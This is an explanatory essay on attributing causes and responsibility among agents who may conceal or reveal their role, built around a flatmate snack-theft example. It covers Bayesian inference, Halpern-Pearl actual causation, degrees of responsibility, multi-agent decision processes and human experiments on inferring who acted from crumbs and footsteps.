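# Working out which agent caused an outcome when agents may hide or reveal their role

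## The problem and the concepts it needs

Attribution is a judgement, usually expressed as a probability, about which of several agents caused an outcome. Courts make such judgements, and so do engineers working out which of several cooperating AI agents caused a task to fail. The problem changes when the agents can foresee the investigation, because they may then act so that the investigator overlooks them, mistakes them for someone else, or recognises them.

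A simple household example contains most of the difficulty. Ana, Ben and Cara share a flat, and nobody else has a key. Cara comes home to find that the snack she left in the fridge is gone and that there are crumbs on the floor between the fridge and the bedrooms. She wants to know who took the snack. *Leave a trace*, by Teo, Wu and colleagues, uses a similar setting for experiments in which one of two flatmates takes a third flatmate's snack and drops crumbs on the way back to their room, without knowing exactly where the crumbs will fall.

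Ana and Ben are the suspects, the agents who could have caused the effect. The culprit is the one who did cause it, whether or not they did anything wrong, so a flatmate who throws out a mouldy snack is also a culprit. Cara is the investigator.

### Four questions about one snack

"Who took it?" sounds like a single question, but Cara needs answers to four.

- Which act took place? Someone may have eaten the snack, binned it or moved it to another shelf. The crumbs may date from breakfast.
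- Who performed the act?
- Did the act make the difference? If Ben was about to raid the fridge himself, Cara would have lost her snack whatever Ana did.
- What did the agent know? Ana may have read Cara's name on the box, or she may have taken the snack for her own.

Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. If a camera above the fridge showed Ana eating the snack, Cara would still not know whether Ben had the same plan or whether Ana had noticed the label. For a similar reason, Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, separates the yes-or-no question of whether an agent is a cause from the agent's degree of responsibility and blame.

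### What suspects hide, and why some want recognition

A suspect can hide the answer to each question. Ana can hide the event itself by buying an identical snack and putting it in the fridge before Cara gets home, so that no inquiry starts. She can hide her identity by sweeping up the crumbs, or by walking back past Ben's door so that they fall there. The second method is framing, which means acting so that the evidence points to another suspect. She can hide the causal link, for instance by leaving the fridge door ajar so that Cara thinks the snack spoiled and somebody threw it away. Or she can hide what she knew, by peeling the label off the box and saying she thought the snack was hers. A suspect who hides only her knowledge can admit everything else, so her claim is easy to make and hard to disprove.

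Ben may instead want Cara to find out the truth. If he is innocent, he wants her to recognise that, and he may deliberately leave signs that he spent the evening elsewhere. If he did take the snack, he may still want her to know. He might have thrown it out because it was mouldy, scrubbed the shelf, and want some thanks. Or he might have taken it because Cara ate his yoghurt last week, and she will learn nothing from the reprisal unless she knows who carried it out. But Ana can also claim to have scrubbed the shelf, so Cara has to consider who else might have produced a display of responsibility, much as she would with a suspicious trail of crumbs.

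### Theory of mind

Both hiding and investigating depend on theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term for attributing mental states to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody observes these states directly and because the attributions help predict behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) list the states as desires, intentions and beliefs, including false ones. Cara uses theory of mind when she predicts how Ben would walk if he wanted to get a snack back to his room, and when she considers whether Ana could have believed that the snack was her own.

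The attributions can also nest, as in "she thinks that I think". Ana plans her detour because she expects Cara to believe that Ben did it. This is first-order theory of mind, because Ana is reasoning about Cara's belief. If Cara suspects the detour, she thinks that Ana expects her to believe that Ben did it. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, call this second-order theory of mind, reasoning about how someone else reasons about mental states. The nesting has no logical limit, but people do have a limit, and Premack and Woodruff remark that about four steps are enough to make them uncomfortable.

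### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

Whether Ana's act made the difference is a matter of how the evening would have gone without it, and a structural causal model gives Cara a way to work that out. Such a model consists of variables and of equations that give each variable's value in terms of its immediate causes. Let every variable be 1 for yes and 0 for no, and suppose that Ana reaches the kitchen before Ben:

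- Ana takes = Ana hungry
- Ben takes = Ben hungry × (1 − Ana takes)
- Snack missing = the larger of Ana takes and Ben takes

The middle equation means that Ben takes the snack if he is hungry and Ana has left it there. The two hunger variables get their values from outside the model. If both flatmates are hungry, the equations give one result, in which Ana takes the snack, Ben does not, and the snack is missing.

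An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains, it overrides the equation for that variable and leaves the other equations unchanged. If a phone call keeps Ana in her room, Cara replaces the first equation with "Ana takes = 0" and solves the rest again. Ben now finds the snack and takes it, so it is still missing.

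In that calculation, Cara evaluated a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if some variable had been different. "Had Ana not taken the snack, it would still be in the fridge" is false on an evening when both flatmates are hungry, but true if Ben has already eaten. Ana's act and her crumbs are the same on both evenings, so Cara cannot learn from the crumbs whether the act made the difference and has to find out whether Ben had already eaten.

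The example also shows that a bare counterfactual test, which defines a cause as something without which the effect would not have occurred, can give the wrong answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives this definition as the basic idea of a family of theories. On the evening when both are hungry, the test implies that Ana is not a cause, even though she did the eating. A workable definition of an actual cause (the event that caused this particular outcome) therefore needs more than this test.

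Cara can add the crumbs to the model as another variable, with an equation that makes their position depend on who took the snack. If a robot vacuum cleaner on its usual round pushes the crumbs to Ben's door, it intervenes only on the crumbs. The snack is still missing and Ana still took it, because an intervention changes only what is downstream of it.

It is different if Ana pushes them there. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher James Woodward treats an intervention as a process that operates independently of the other variables in the model. Ana's sweeping isn't independent, since she sweeps because she took the snack. Cara therefore has to give the tampering its own equation, with Ana's theft and Ana's beliefs about how Cara will investigate among its causes.

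### Bayes' rule in odds form

The calculations so far run from causes to effects. Cara has an effect in front of her, the crumbs, and has to reason back to a culprit. Bayes' rule is the standard tool for this. Teo and colleagues use it in its usual form, in which the probability that a suspect did it, given the evidence, is proportional to the prior probability of that suspect multiplied by the probability of the evidence if that suspect did it. Dividing Ana's version by Ben's removes the constant of proportionality and leaves the odds form, with E for the evidence:

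P(Ana | E) / P(Ben | E) = [P(E | Ana) / P(E | Ben)] × [P(Ana) / P(Ben)]

The last factor is the prior odds, Cara's view before she looked at the floor. The middle factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if Ana did it than if Ben did.

Suppose the crumbs lie beside the sofa. Ana's shortest way back passes the sofa and Ben's barely does, so Cara puts the chance of crumbs there at 0.3 if Ana took the snack and 0.1 if Ben did. The likelihood ratio is 3. If Cara first suspected both equally, the odds are 3 to 1 that Ana took it, a probability of 75 per cent. If Ben takes snacks twice as often as Ana, the prior odds that it was Ana are 1 to 2, the final odds are 3 to 2, and the probability drops to 60 per cent.

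For a second clue, such as a wrapper in the bin, Cara multiplies the odds again by that clue's ratio. This is valid only if the clues are independent given who the culprit is. Clues that one person may have planted together are not independent in this way, and multiplying by both ratios would count a single deception twice.

The arithmetic is easy, but finding the 0.3 and the 0.1 is hard because Cara has to judge how each flatmate would have walked. Inverse planning means working back from behaviour to the goals, beliefs or identity of the planner who would most probably have produced it.

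### Evidence from agents who expect an inquiry

Now suppose Ben knows Cara will look for crumbs and deliberately takes the long way round by the sofa. If this raises the chance of crumbs in that spot, given that Ben is the culprit, from 0.1 to 0.3, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the crumbs give Cara no evidence about who did it. If the chance rises to 0.6 instead, the ratio is one half, and the crumbs now favour Ben as the culprit by 2 to 1. So the same crumbs in the same place can support different conclusions, depending on what Ben believes about Cara.

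Attribution among such agents is more than a technical matter because they can adapt to the investigator's methods. A plumber who learns how rust forms can apply that knowledge to every later pipe, because rust forms in the same way whether or not a plumber will come. Cara's likelihoods are not stable in this way. If she announces that she relies on crumbs, she changes where the next crumbs will fall, and a more precise map of the floor may only give her a more precise record of the trail that Ben laid for her. Teo and colleagues expect suspects to act differently depending on which sources of evidence they believe the investigator has. A source the suspects have not thought of, such as a neighbour who hears footsteps through the ceiling, is therefore worth more to Cara than an equally accurate one that they know about.

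Juries face the same problem with higher stakes. Teo and colleagues cite the criminal trial of O. J. Simpson, whose lawyers argued that the police had planted evidence, including his blood at the scene. To weigh that argument, a juror had to estimate the probability of finding the blood if Simpson was guilty, and the probability of finding it if he was innocent and somebody wanted him to look guilty. The alleged planters were investigators, so the motives of people other than suspects can also affect a likelihood.

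### Levels of reasoning and equilibrium

If Ben takes Cara's reasoning into account, Cara should take his into account, then he should allow for that, and so on. Game theorists have two main ways of dealing with this regress, and a simplified version of the case shows how they differ. In this version, Ana and Ben are equally likely to be the culprit. The culprit either walks straight back, leaving crumbs by their own door, or takes a detour, leaving crumbs by the other flatmate's door. Cara accuses either the flatmate whose door has the crumbs or the other one.

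One approach lets each side reason a fixed number of levels deep. A naive suspect ignores Cara and walks straight back. A naive investigator assumes this and accuses whoever has crumbs at the door. A sophisticated suspect exploits that assumption by making the detour, and a sophisticated investigator expects the detour and accuses the other flatmate. At the next level, the suspect walks straight back as a bluff. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) surveys level-k models, in which the chain starts from a strategically naive guess about the other side and each level is the best response to the level below. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004), each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. In both models, players believe they reason more deeply than everyone else, and they can be wrong.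 Reasoning more deeply doesn't prevent mistakes, because if Cara expects a detour that a naive thief never thought of, she accuses the innocent flatmate every time.

The other approach is to find an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which each player does as well as possible given what the others do. Camerer and colleagues split this into two requirements, that the players are rational and that their beliefs about each other are correct. In the stripped-down game, no fixed pair of choices is an equilibrium, because one player would always do better by switching. If a detour has no drawback for the culprit, then in the only equilibrium the culprit takes it half the time and Cara chooses between her two readings of the crumbs with equal probability. The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, and she is right half the time, the same as if she had ignored the crumbs and flipped a coin.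 Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure, and de Weerd and colleagues note that its only equilibrium is to play each option with equal probability.

That result depends on how well the culprit can control the evidence and how much trouble that takes. If a detour were more trouble than being accused, the culprit would walk straight back and the crumbs would keep their full value as evidence. They would keep some of that value if they fell so unpredictably that even a detour usually left them by the culprit's own door.

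Which approach fits depends largely on the players' experience. Crawford and colleagues argue that equilibrium is easiest to justify when players have had enough experience of similar games to learn their way to it. Without that experience, they would have to work it out by thought alone, which is implausible in many games because the reasoning is too complex. Flatmates who have stolen each other's food every week for years may well have settled into something like an equilibrium. After a first theft, Cara does better to work out how many steps ahead Ana and Ben are likely to have thought.

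## When an agent counts as a cause of an outcome

Under the simple counterfactual test, which lawyers call the but-for test, Ana does not count as a cause on the evening when both flatmates are hungry. The best-known repairs keep the test but change the circumstances in which the investigator applies it.

### Overdetermination and pre-emption

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes two companies that dump pollutant into the same river. Company A dumps 100 kilograms, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a but-for cause, because the fish would have survived without its load. If it takes 80, only A is a but-for cause, because A's load was enough to kill the fish without B's. If it takes 50, either load alone would have killed the fish, so neither company is a but-for cause, a situation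 philosophers call overdetermination.

In pre-emption, one agent causes the outcome before another agent's action can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Both have perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so Suzy is not a cause under the but-for test. Neither is Billy, which is correct, but the test therefore fails to distinguish between them. Ana and the hungry Ben are another example of pre-emption.

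A good definition should treat these cases differently. Both companies' waste reached the fish, whereas only one rock touched the bottle.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition and its three versions

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and updated it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. All three versions work on a structural causal model with the outside circumstances filled in. A fact about one or more variables, such as "Suzy throws", is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

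1. The fact and the outcome both occurred.
2. In suitable circumstances, the outcome depends on the fact.
3. No smaller part of the fact meets conditions 1 and 2. Without this condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire.

The versions differ only in condition 2. In the original version, the investigator may set some of the other variables to any values, including ones they did not actually have. Under those settings, some change to the suspected cause must prevent the outcome. If the suspected cause keeps its actual value, the outcome must still occur under the same settings, even if she resets any of the remaining variables to their actual values.

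The 2005 update requires the outcome to still occur when the investigator applies only some of her hypothetical settings. Halpern illustrates the reason with a prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots his own. Under the original version, A's loading is a cause of death because it would have mattered if B had shot and C had not. Under the update it isn't, because if only C's action changes, B still does not shoot and the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun.

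In the 2015 version, the investigator may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values, so the requirement that the outcome still occur under her settings automatically holds.

When the river's lethal dose is 50 kilograms, the original and updated versions let her suppose that A dumped nothing. The fish then die if B dumps and live if B doesn't, so B is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is A. The 2015 version doesn't allow that supposition, and holding either company at its actual load leaves enough poison to kill the fish. She has to change both loads at once, so the cause is the two acts of dumping together, and each company is only part of a cause.

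In the rock example, the answer depends on which variables the model contains. If it records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, it has the same structure as the river example, and Suzy's and Billy's throws get the same verdict. Adding a variable for each rock that records whether it hits separates them, provided Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock has missed. Under the 2015 version, the investigator freezes "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value of no and removes Suzy's throw. The bottle then survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because whichever variables the investigator freezes at their actual values, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle without it.

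The older versions give the same verdict but take more steps. If we suppose that Suzy did not throw, the outcome depends on Billy's throw. But if we then set "Billy's rock hits" back to its actual value of no, the bottle does not break, so Billy fails condition 2. In the flat, Cara holds "Ben takes" at 0 and removes Ana's act. The snack then stays in the fridge, so Ana is a cause under every version.

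| Case | But-for causes | Causes in the 2001 and 2005 versions | Causes in the 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| River, lethal dose 120 kg | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| River, lethal dose 80 kg | A | A, and sometimes B | A |
| River, lethal dose 50 kg | Neither alone | A and B | A and B only jointly |
| Rocks, with hits in the model | Neither alone | Suzy | Suzy |

The older versions only sometimes count B as a cause because they depend on what A could have done. If A could have dumped 50 kilograms, B is a cause, because B's 60 would then have pushed the total past the lethal dose of 80. If A could only have dumped 0 or 100, B isn't a cause. Halpern notes that the law typically aims to count B as a contributor, and doubts that this should depend on A's options.

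The older versions can also count too many agents as causes. In an election won by 17 votes to 2, the two losing voters are not causes of the victory, but adding a third candidate who receives no votes makes them causes. If eight of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate, a losing voter who did the same would have produced a tie at 9 to 9, so that voter's actual choice would have mattered. The 2015 version doesn't have this consequence.

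None of this proves the 2015 definition correct. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is correct, and he judges them by how they handle examples. The choice of variables is a more practical concern for an investigator, because a model that omits whose rock hit the bottle cannot distinguish the culprit from someone who was merely ready to act.

### Degree of responsibility

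A yes-or-no definition gives the same answer for a voter in a landslide and a voter in a close election. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, grade the answer using the original 2001 version. If an act is not a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it is a cause, the degree is

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that act.

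Suppose 11 people vote and the candidate wins 11 to 0. If one voter had switched sides, the candidate would still have won. But if five others had already switched, the result would have been 6 to 5, and that voter's switch would have reversed it. So k, the number of other votes that must change before one voter becomes decisive, is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, each member of the majority is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 1,001 to 0, k is 500 and the degree is 1/501.

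The degrees do not add up to a fixed total. They sum to 6 for the six winning voters in the 6 to 5 vote, and to 11/6 for the eleven in the 11 to 0 vote. A low degree means that many other things would have had to change before the outcome depended on this agent.

In pre-emption, the degree of responsibility again depends on how the investigator sets up the case. If she has to suppose that Billy does not throw, she makes one change, and Suzy's degree is 1/2. If she may leave Billy's throw in place and hold fixed the fact that his rock did not hit, she changes nothing, and Suzy's degree is 1. Chockler and Halpern observe that it may be unreasonable to suppose that a thrower with perfect aim misses, and that ruling this out brings the degree back to 1/2. Cara must likewise decide whether she may suppose that a hungry Ben finds the snack and leaves it alone.

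The measure counts changes but ignores their size. In Halpern's example, two voters are on the winning side, one controlling 1,000 votes and the other a single vote. If the large voter could have split the 1,000 votes evenly, that one change would have made the single vote decisive, so the small voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Few people would call the small voter half as responsible as someone who decided the outcome alone. The measure also assumes that the investigator knows all the facts; Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame accounts for what the agent knew.

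### When agents react to one another

The examples so far have few variables, and their agents react little. Teams of robots or software agents make long series of decisions, and each agent sees only part of the situation. A common model of such teams is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step the world is in some state, and every agent receives an observation of it and chooses an action. The state and the actions determine the probabilities of the next state. Each agent has an information state, which holds whatever it uses to decide, and a policy, which gives the probability of each action in that information state.

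An investigator cannot work out from probabilities alone what would have happened this time if agent 1 had acted differently. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) therefore rewrites the process as a structural causal model, replacing every random step with a fixed equation plus an independent noise variable. For instance, the next state becomes a function of the previous state, the previous actions and a noise term. Observations, information states and actions get equations of the same kind. To evaluate a counterfactual, the investigator keeps the noise as it was, overrides one action and recomputes everything that follows.

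The rewriting can be done in more than one way. Suppose that Ben visits the kitchen half the time, whether or not music is playing. In one model, he goes whenever a coin lands heads. In another, he goes on heads when music is playing and on tails when it isn't. Both models fit the observed frequencies, but turning off the music would always have changed Ben's choice in the second model and never in the first. Triantafyllou and colleagues use a class of models, called Gumbel-Max models, that excludes one type of counterintuitive counterfactual. They acknowledge that the choice of model can affect which actions count as causes.

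Agents' reactions make it harder to identify causes even when no one disputes the model. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and his policy is to use the second only if the water is still clean. He poisons it at the first chance, and the victim dies. Without the first poisoning, he would have poisoned the water at the second chance, so saving the victim requires preventing both. The but-for test, extended to sets of actions, therefore counts the first poisoning and his later decision to leave the water alone as jointly the cause of death. It is odd to count leaving the water alone as part of what killed the victim. The 2015 Halpern-Pearl version avoids this by holding the later action fixed at "leave alone", which makes the first poisoning a cause by itself.

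But freezing gives the wrong answer in a companion example. A bodyguard puts an antidote in either the water or the wine, and the assassin, who is watching, poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If the poison is frozen in the wine and the antidote is moved there, the victim lives, so the 2015 version counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death. Yet the assassin poisoned the wine only because the antidote was in the water, and neither choice would have saved the victim. Halpern and others have proposed ignoring abnormal suppositions, such as the assassin poisoning the protected drink, but Triantafyllou and colleagues show that the death then has no cause.

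Their own definition starts from a smallest set of actions that the investigator must control to change the outcome. For each action in the set, she compares the information the agent actually had with the information it would have had in the altered course of events. The action is part of the cause if the information is the same, and otherwise it is only a contingency, which she must hold fixed while testing the cause. In the water example, the earlier poisoning is the cause and the later restraint is a contingency. In the wine example, changing the assassin's action alone saves the victim, so any set that also includes the bodyguard's action is larger than necessary. In the flat example, Ana's act is the cause and Ben's inaction is a contingency, because he would have found a snack in the fridge on the altered evening.

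Triantafyllou and colleagues studied how often this matters, using a team version of the card game Goofspiel. They counted an action as misclassified if its classification differed from the one given by the new definition. In a configuration where the two agents took 12 actions between them, the 2015 version misclassified at least two actions in most of the lost or drawn games, and the but-for test misclassified at least three. Correcting such errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change in any game was 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the scoring method.

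### Lowering one's own score

One way to measure an agent's degree of responsibility for a whole sequence is to divide the number of its own actions in a cause by the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency, then take the highest such fraction over all causes. This adapts Chockler and Halpern's measure, and Triantafyllou and colleagues point out a loophole in it. An assassin who would have poisoned the water only once has a degree of 1. If he would have tried again if he had held back the first time, his second attempt counts toward the total as a contingency, and his degree drops to 1/2 even though he was more determined to kill.

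They fix this by leaving an agent's own contingencies out of the total, so the assassin's degree is 1 under either policy. Their revised measure also averages over many causes instead of taking only the most damaging one, because an agent with many ways to change the outcome had more power over it. However, the correction covers only the agent's own back-up plans. If an accomplice would have made the second attempt, the accomplice's action still counts in the total and the assassin's degree is 1/2 again.

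### Finding the causes in practice

The outcome of even a small game can have many causes. One five-card Goofspiel game that ended 0 to 0 had 19 combinations of cause, alternative action and contingency under the new definition. Checking whether a given act is a cause is also hard in general. Halpern proves that the problem is NP-complete for single acts under the 2015 version, so with every known method the search can become extremely long as the model grows.

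*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) shortens the search for action changes that alter the outcome. It uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising branches of a decision tree more often than others. The algorithm picks a time step, an agent and an alternative action, then either tests whether the outcome changes or adds another change. When a set of changes alters the outcome, the algorithm discards the larger sets that contain it. In the card game Euchre with ten cards per player, it found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps, whereas exhaustively searching a single game could take more than 10 billion. In Spades with ten cards, the figures were 350,000 and up to 6.2 billion. The experiments limited each cause and its contingency to four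 actions in total.

Those results assume that the investigator knows the noise, meaning the exact outcome of every chance event in the game. When the algorithm had to infer this from the record of play, it came within 0.25 of the exact degrees in more than 75 per cent of runs. That margin is wide, given that a single back-up lowers a culprit's degree from 1 to 1/2. Triantafyllou and Radanovic conclude that unlimited computing time would not remove the error if the record contains too little information about the chance events. In all these experiments the investigator also knows who took each action and what policy each agent followed, which an agent with something to hide would try to conceal.

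### Splitting an effect among agents

Another approach, used in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021), divides a team's average shortfall among its agents. The shortfall is the gap between the team's expected return and the best it could have achieved. This suits a review of long-run performance better than an inquiry into one event. The simplest score for an agent is how much it could have improved the return by changing only its own behaviour. This score fails when agents depend on each other. If two robots must both learn to lift a crate before either is useful, each scores zero even though the crate stays on the floor.

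The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, handles this by averaging an agent's contribution over the different groups of teammates who might already have improved. If lifting the crate is worth 10, each robot contributes 0 when the other hasn't improved and 10 when it has, so each gets 5 and the scores add up to the whole shortfall. But Triantafyllou and colleagues show that under the Shapley value, an agent can receive more blame for adopting a policy that helps the team. The related Banzhaf index, which weights all groups equally, can assign more total blame than the shortfall. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that avoids both faults but leaves some of the shortfall unassigned. They also require that ignorance of an agent's policy never increase its blame. They name this rule after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty persons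 escape than that one innocent suffer.

Later work applies this accounting to single events. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, simulated a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. The treatment failed, but it would have had an 82 per cent chance of success if the clinician had overridden the assistant at step 10 and given vasopressors instead of mechanical ventilation.

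To measure how much of the override's effect comes through the agents' later actions, the analysis keeps the actual treatment at step 10 but has both agents act afterwards as they would have after the override. This alone raises the probability of success by about 37 percentage points, or 45.6 per cent of the effect. The remaining 54.4 per cent depends on what the override would have done to the patient's condition. The Shapley value then divides the agents' part between clinician and assistant. Attribution benefits from distinguishing an agent that changes an outcome directly from one that does so by changing what others do, and a single number for the whole effect doesn't show this difference. The method requires a full causal model of the patient and both agents, which is available in a simulator but not in a hospital.

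### Whether people judge this way

People's judgements respond to counterfactuals. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that Chockler and Halpern's measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg cite Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) among work that ties a person's causal role to what would have happened without them.

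Wu and colleagues tested the idea with animated figures. A red figure tries to reach a star before time runs out, and a blue figure, who can move boxes, tries to help or hinder. One group of participants judged what blue intended, another judged whether red would have succeeded without blue, and a third rated how responsible blue was for the result. The researchers then used the first two groups' answers to predict the responsibility ratings. With simple figures, predictions from the intention judgments alone correlated with the ratings at 0.90, and predictions from the counterfactual judgments alone at 0.68. Using both raised the correlation to 0.93.

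The relative fits changed in a second experiment, where red tried to read blue's intentions and blue could pretend to help. The counterfactual alone fit average ratings at 0.86, intention alone at 0.83 and the two combined at 0.92, but the combination best described only 14 of the 50 individual participants. A third experiment extended the counterfactual to red's beliefs. Participants who had seen blue help or hinder red in an earlier round rated red's responsibility for failing the next round at 72.7 on a 100-point scale, compared with 44.0 among those who had not.

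In two scenes from the simple version, blue deliberately blocks red's way to the star. Participants held blue less responsible in the scene where the block was redundant because red would have run out of time anyway.

### "It would have happened anyway"

This defence can therefore be both true and useful for a culprit. It is true of either company when 50 kilograms are enough, of every voter at 11 to 0, and of Ana when Ben is hungry. Ana is still a cause under all of the Halpern-Pearl versions, but the defence can lower her degree of responsibility to 1/2, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that observers will also judge her less harshly.

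A suspect who expects an inquiry can also make the defence true in advance. Ana can wait for an evening when Ben is hungry. A committee member who already has the six votes she needs can keep lobbying until all eleven members agree, which reduces her degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/6 without changing the result. Cara cannot tell from the crumbs whether Ben was hungry, so she has to ask him, and he has good reason to say that he wasn't.

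## Inferring who acted from the traces left behind

Cara can use the crumbs to help work out who took the snack, though not whether Ben was hungry. This is easiest when neither flatmate expects her to look, because each would then walk back to their room in whatever way suits them. Cara can imagine each suspect's walk and judge how well the crumbs fit it.

### Working out the likelihoods

Cara starts with Ana and asks how Ana would get from the fridge to her room. There may be several sensible routes, so Cara gives each one a probability. For each route, she then estimates the chance that it would leave crumbs where she found them. She multiplies the two numbers and adds up the results over all the routes:

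P(crumbs | Ana) = sum over routes of P(crumbs | route) × P(route | Ana)

The first factor depends on how crumbs fall. Cara needs theory of mind for the second, because it depends on where Ana wants to go and how she would try to get there. Cara then repeats the calculation for Ben and puts the two likelihoods into Bayes' rule.

Suppose the crumbs lie beside the bookcase, and whoever took the snack dropped crumbs exactly once, at a random step on the way back. Ana has only one short route, and three of its ten steps pass the bookcase, so the probability of crumbs there is 0.30 if she took the snack. Ben has six short routes, each also ten steps long. Only one passes the bookcase, again for three steps, so the probability is 1/6 × 3/10, or 0.05, if he took it.

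The likelihood ratio is 6. If Cara suspected both flatmates equally beforehand, the odds are now 6 to 1 that it was Ana, a probability of 0.86. But if Ana hardly ever eats snacks and the prior odds were 1 to 4 that it was her, the final odds are 6 to 4, a probability of 0.60.

Cara can count the same information twice when she gets a second clue, even if nobody is trying to mislead her. Suppose a floorboard creaks whenever someone takes the bookcase route, and a neighbour heard it. The creak is certain if Ana went and has a probability of 1/6 if Ben did, so on its own it also favours Ana by 6 to 1. If Cara multiplies the two ratios, she wrongly gets 36 to 1, a probability of 0.97. The crumbs beside the bookcase already mean that the walker took that route, so the creak was bound to happen and the odds stay at 6 to 1. She can avoid the mistake by simulating whole walks, since each simulated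 walk produces crumbs and creaks together.

### Whether people reconstruct the walk

In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger programmed this kind of calculation and compared its results with people's judgements. Their rooms were seven-by-seven grids with a possible goal in each of three corners, up to three doors, sometimes a few walls, and one pile of cookie crumbs. Forty participants looked at 23 rooms and used sliders to rate which goal the absent walker had been heading for and, if there were several doors, which one the walker had used. The door question is close to Cara's, because an investigator who knows whose bedroom each door leads to can infer the suspect from the door.

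The researchers simulated the walker by giving every step a penalty and every goal a reward, and by making efficient routes more probable than wasteful ones. Equally short routes got equal probability, and long detours got almost none. The crumbs were equally likely to fall anywhere on the route, so a four-step route through a given square leaves crumbs there with probability 1/4, and an eight-step route with probability 1/8.

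The model's predictions correlated with the participants' average ratings at 0.94. The model also matched their uncertainty. Where several reconstructions led to different doors or goals, participants spread their ratings in much the same way as the model. The researchers also trained a statistical formula on the participants' own answers, using only surface features such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.49, which suggests that these features explain some, but not most, of the participants' judgments.

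In a second experiment, 40 participants drew the route they thought the walker had taken. On average, the drawn routes were about 17,000 times as probable under the model as under a near-random walker. This is a weak test, because almost any theory in which people walk towards something would beat a random walker. Comparing the two experiments is more informative. Each participant drew only one route per room, but the share of drawn routes that used each door or reached each goal correlated at 0.89 with the ratings from the first experiment. This suggests that people rely on the same reconstructions of the walker's route whether they are rating the possibilities or drawing one.

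The third experiment had two piles of crumbs per room, and participants judged whether one person or two had been there. They had to compare every route one person could have taken past both piles with every pair of routes that together explain them. The correlation with the model dropped to 0.76 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.43 to 0.91). Participants' answers differed most from the model's when the right answer was "probably one" or "probably two". An investigator who doesn't know how many people were involved should expect her intuition to be less reliable.

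These correlations show how people reason, but only indirectly show how often they are right. Unlike Cara, the participants were told by the researchers that somebody had been in the room and had gone directly to one goal, so they didn't have to notice that the crumbs were a trace. Lopez-Brau and colleagues leave open how people recognise such traces, though they think people are probably attuned to signs of someone's presence. They also suggest that understanding both objects and minds may not be enough for this kind of inference without an ability to combine the two. As a possible example, they cite Cheney and Seyfarth's fieldwork on vervet monkeys, which have a rich social life and separate alarm calls for different predators, yet fail to infer from a python's track that a python is nearby.

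### Crumbs and footsteps together

In *Whodunnit?*, Wu, Brockbank and colleagues presented 90 participants with 20 household scenes, each with two suspects, one of whom had fetched a snack or watched television. The researchers knew which suspect it was, so they could measure accuracy. Participants saw pictures of the room before and after the event, heard a recording of it, or both. The pictures could show crumbs, doors left open or a moved remote control. The recordings included footsteps and the sounds of doors and the fridge, but falling crumbs made no sound.

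Sounds and visible traces were useful in different scenes. In one scene, nothing visible had changed, but the recording had 16 steps to the fridge and 16 back, which pointed to the suspect who started farther away. In another, the recording had ten steps each way, which fitted both suspects, but the crumbs showed which one had acted.

Participants answered on a slider between the two suspects, scoring 100 for full confidence in the right one and 50 for leaving the slider in the middle. They averaged about 61 with one kind of evidence and 69 with both. With only two suspects, these scores are lower than they might look, but nobody could have scored 100 throughout because in some scenes either suspect could have produced the evidence.

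In one scene, participants who had both the picture and the recording did worse than those who had only the recording. The crumbs lay closer to one suspect, while the recording had ten steps to the fridge and 22 back, so either suspect might have wandered on the way home. Across all scenes, when participants had both, their accuracy depended more on the picture than on the recording. Wu and colleagues suggest that people may find crumbs easier to use than a count of footsteps, or that the picture made them consider more explanations.

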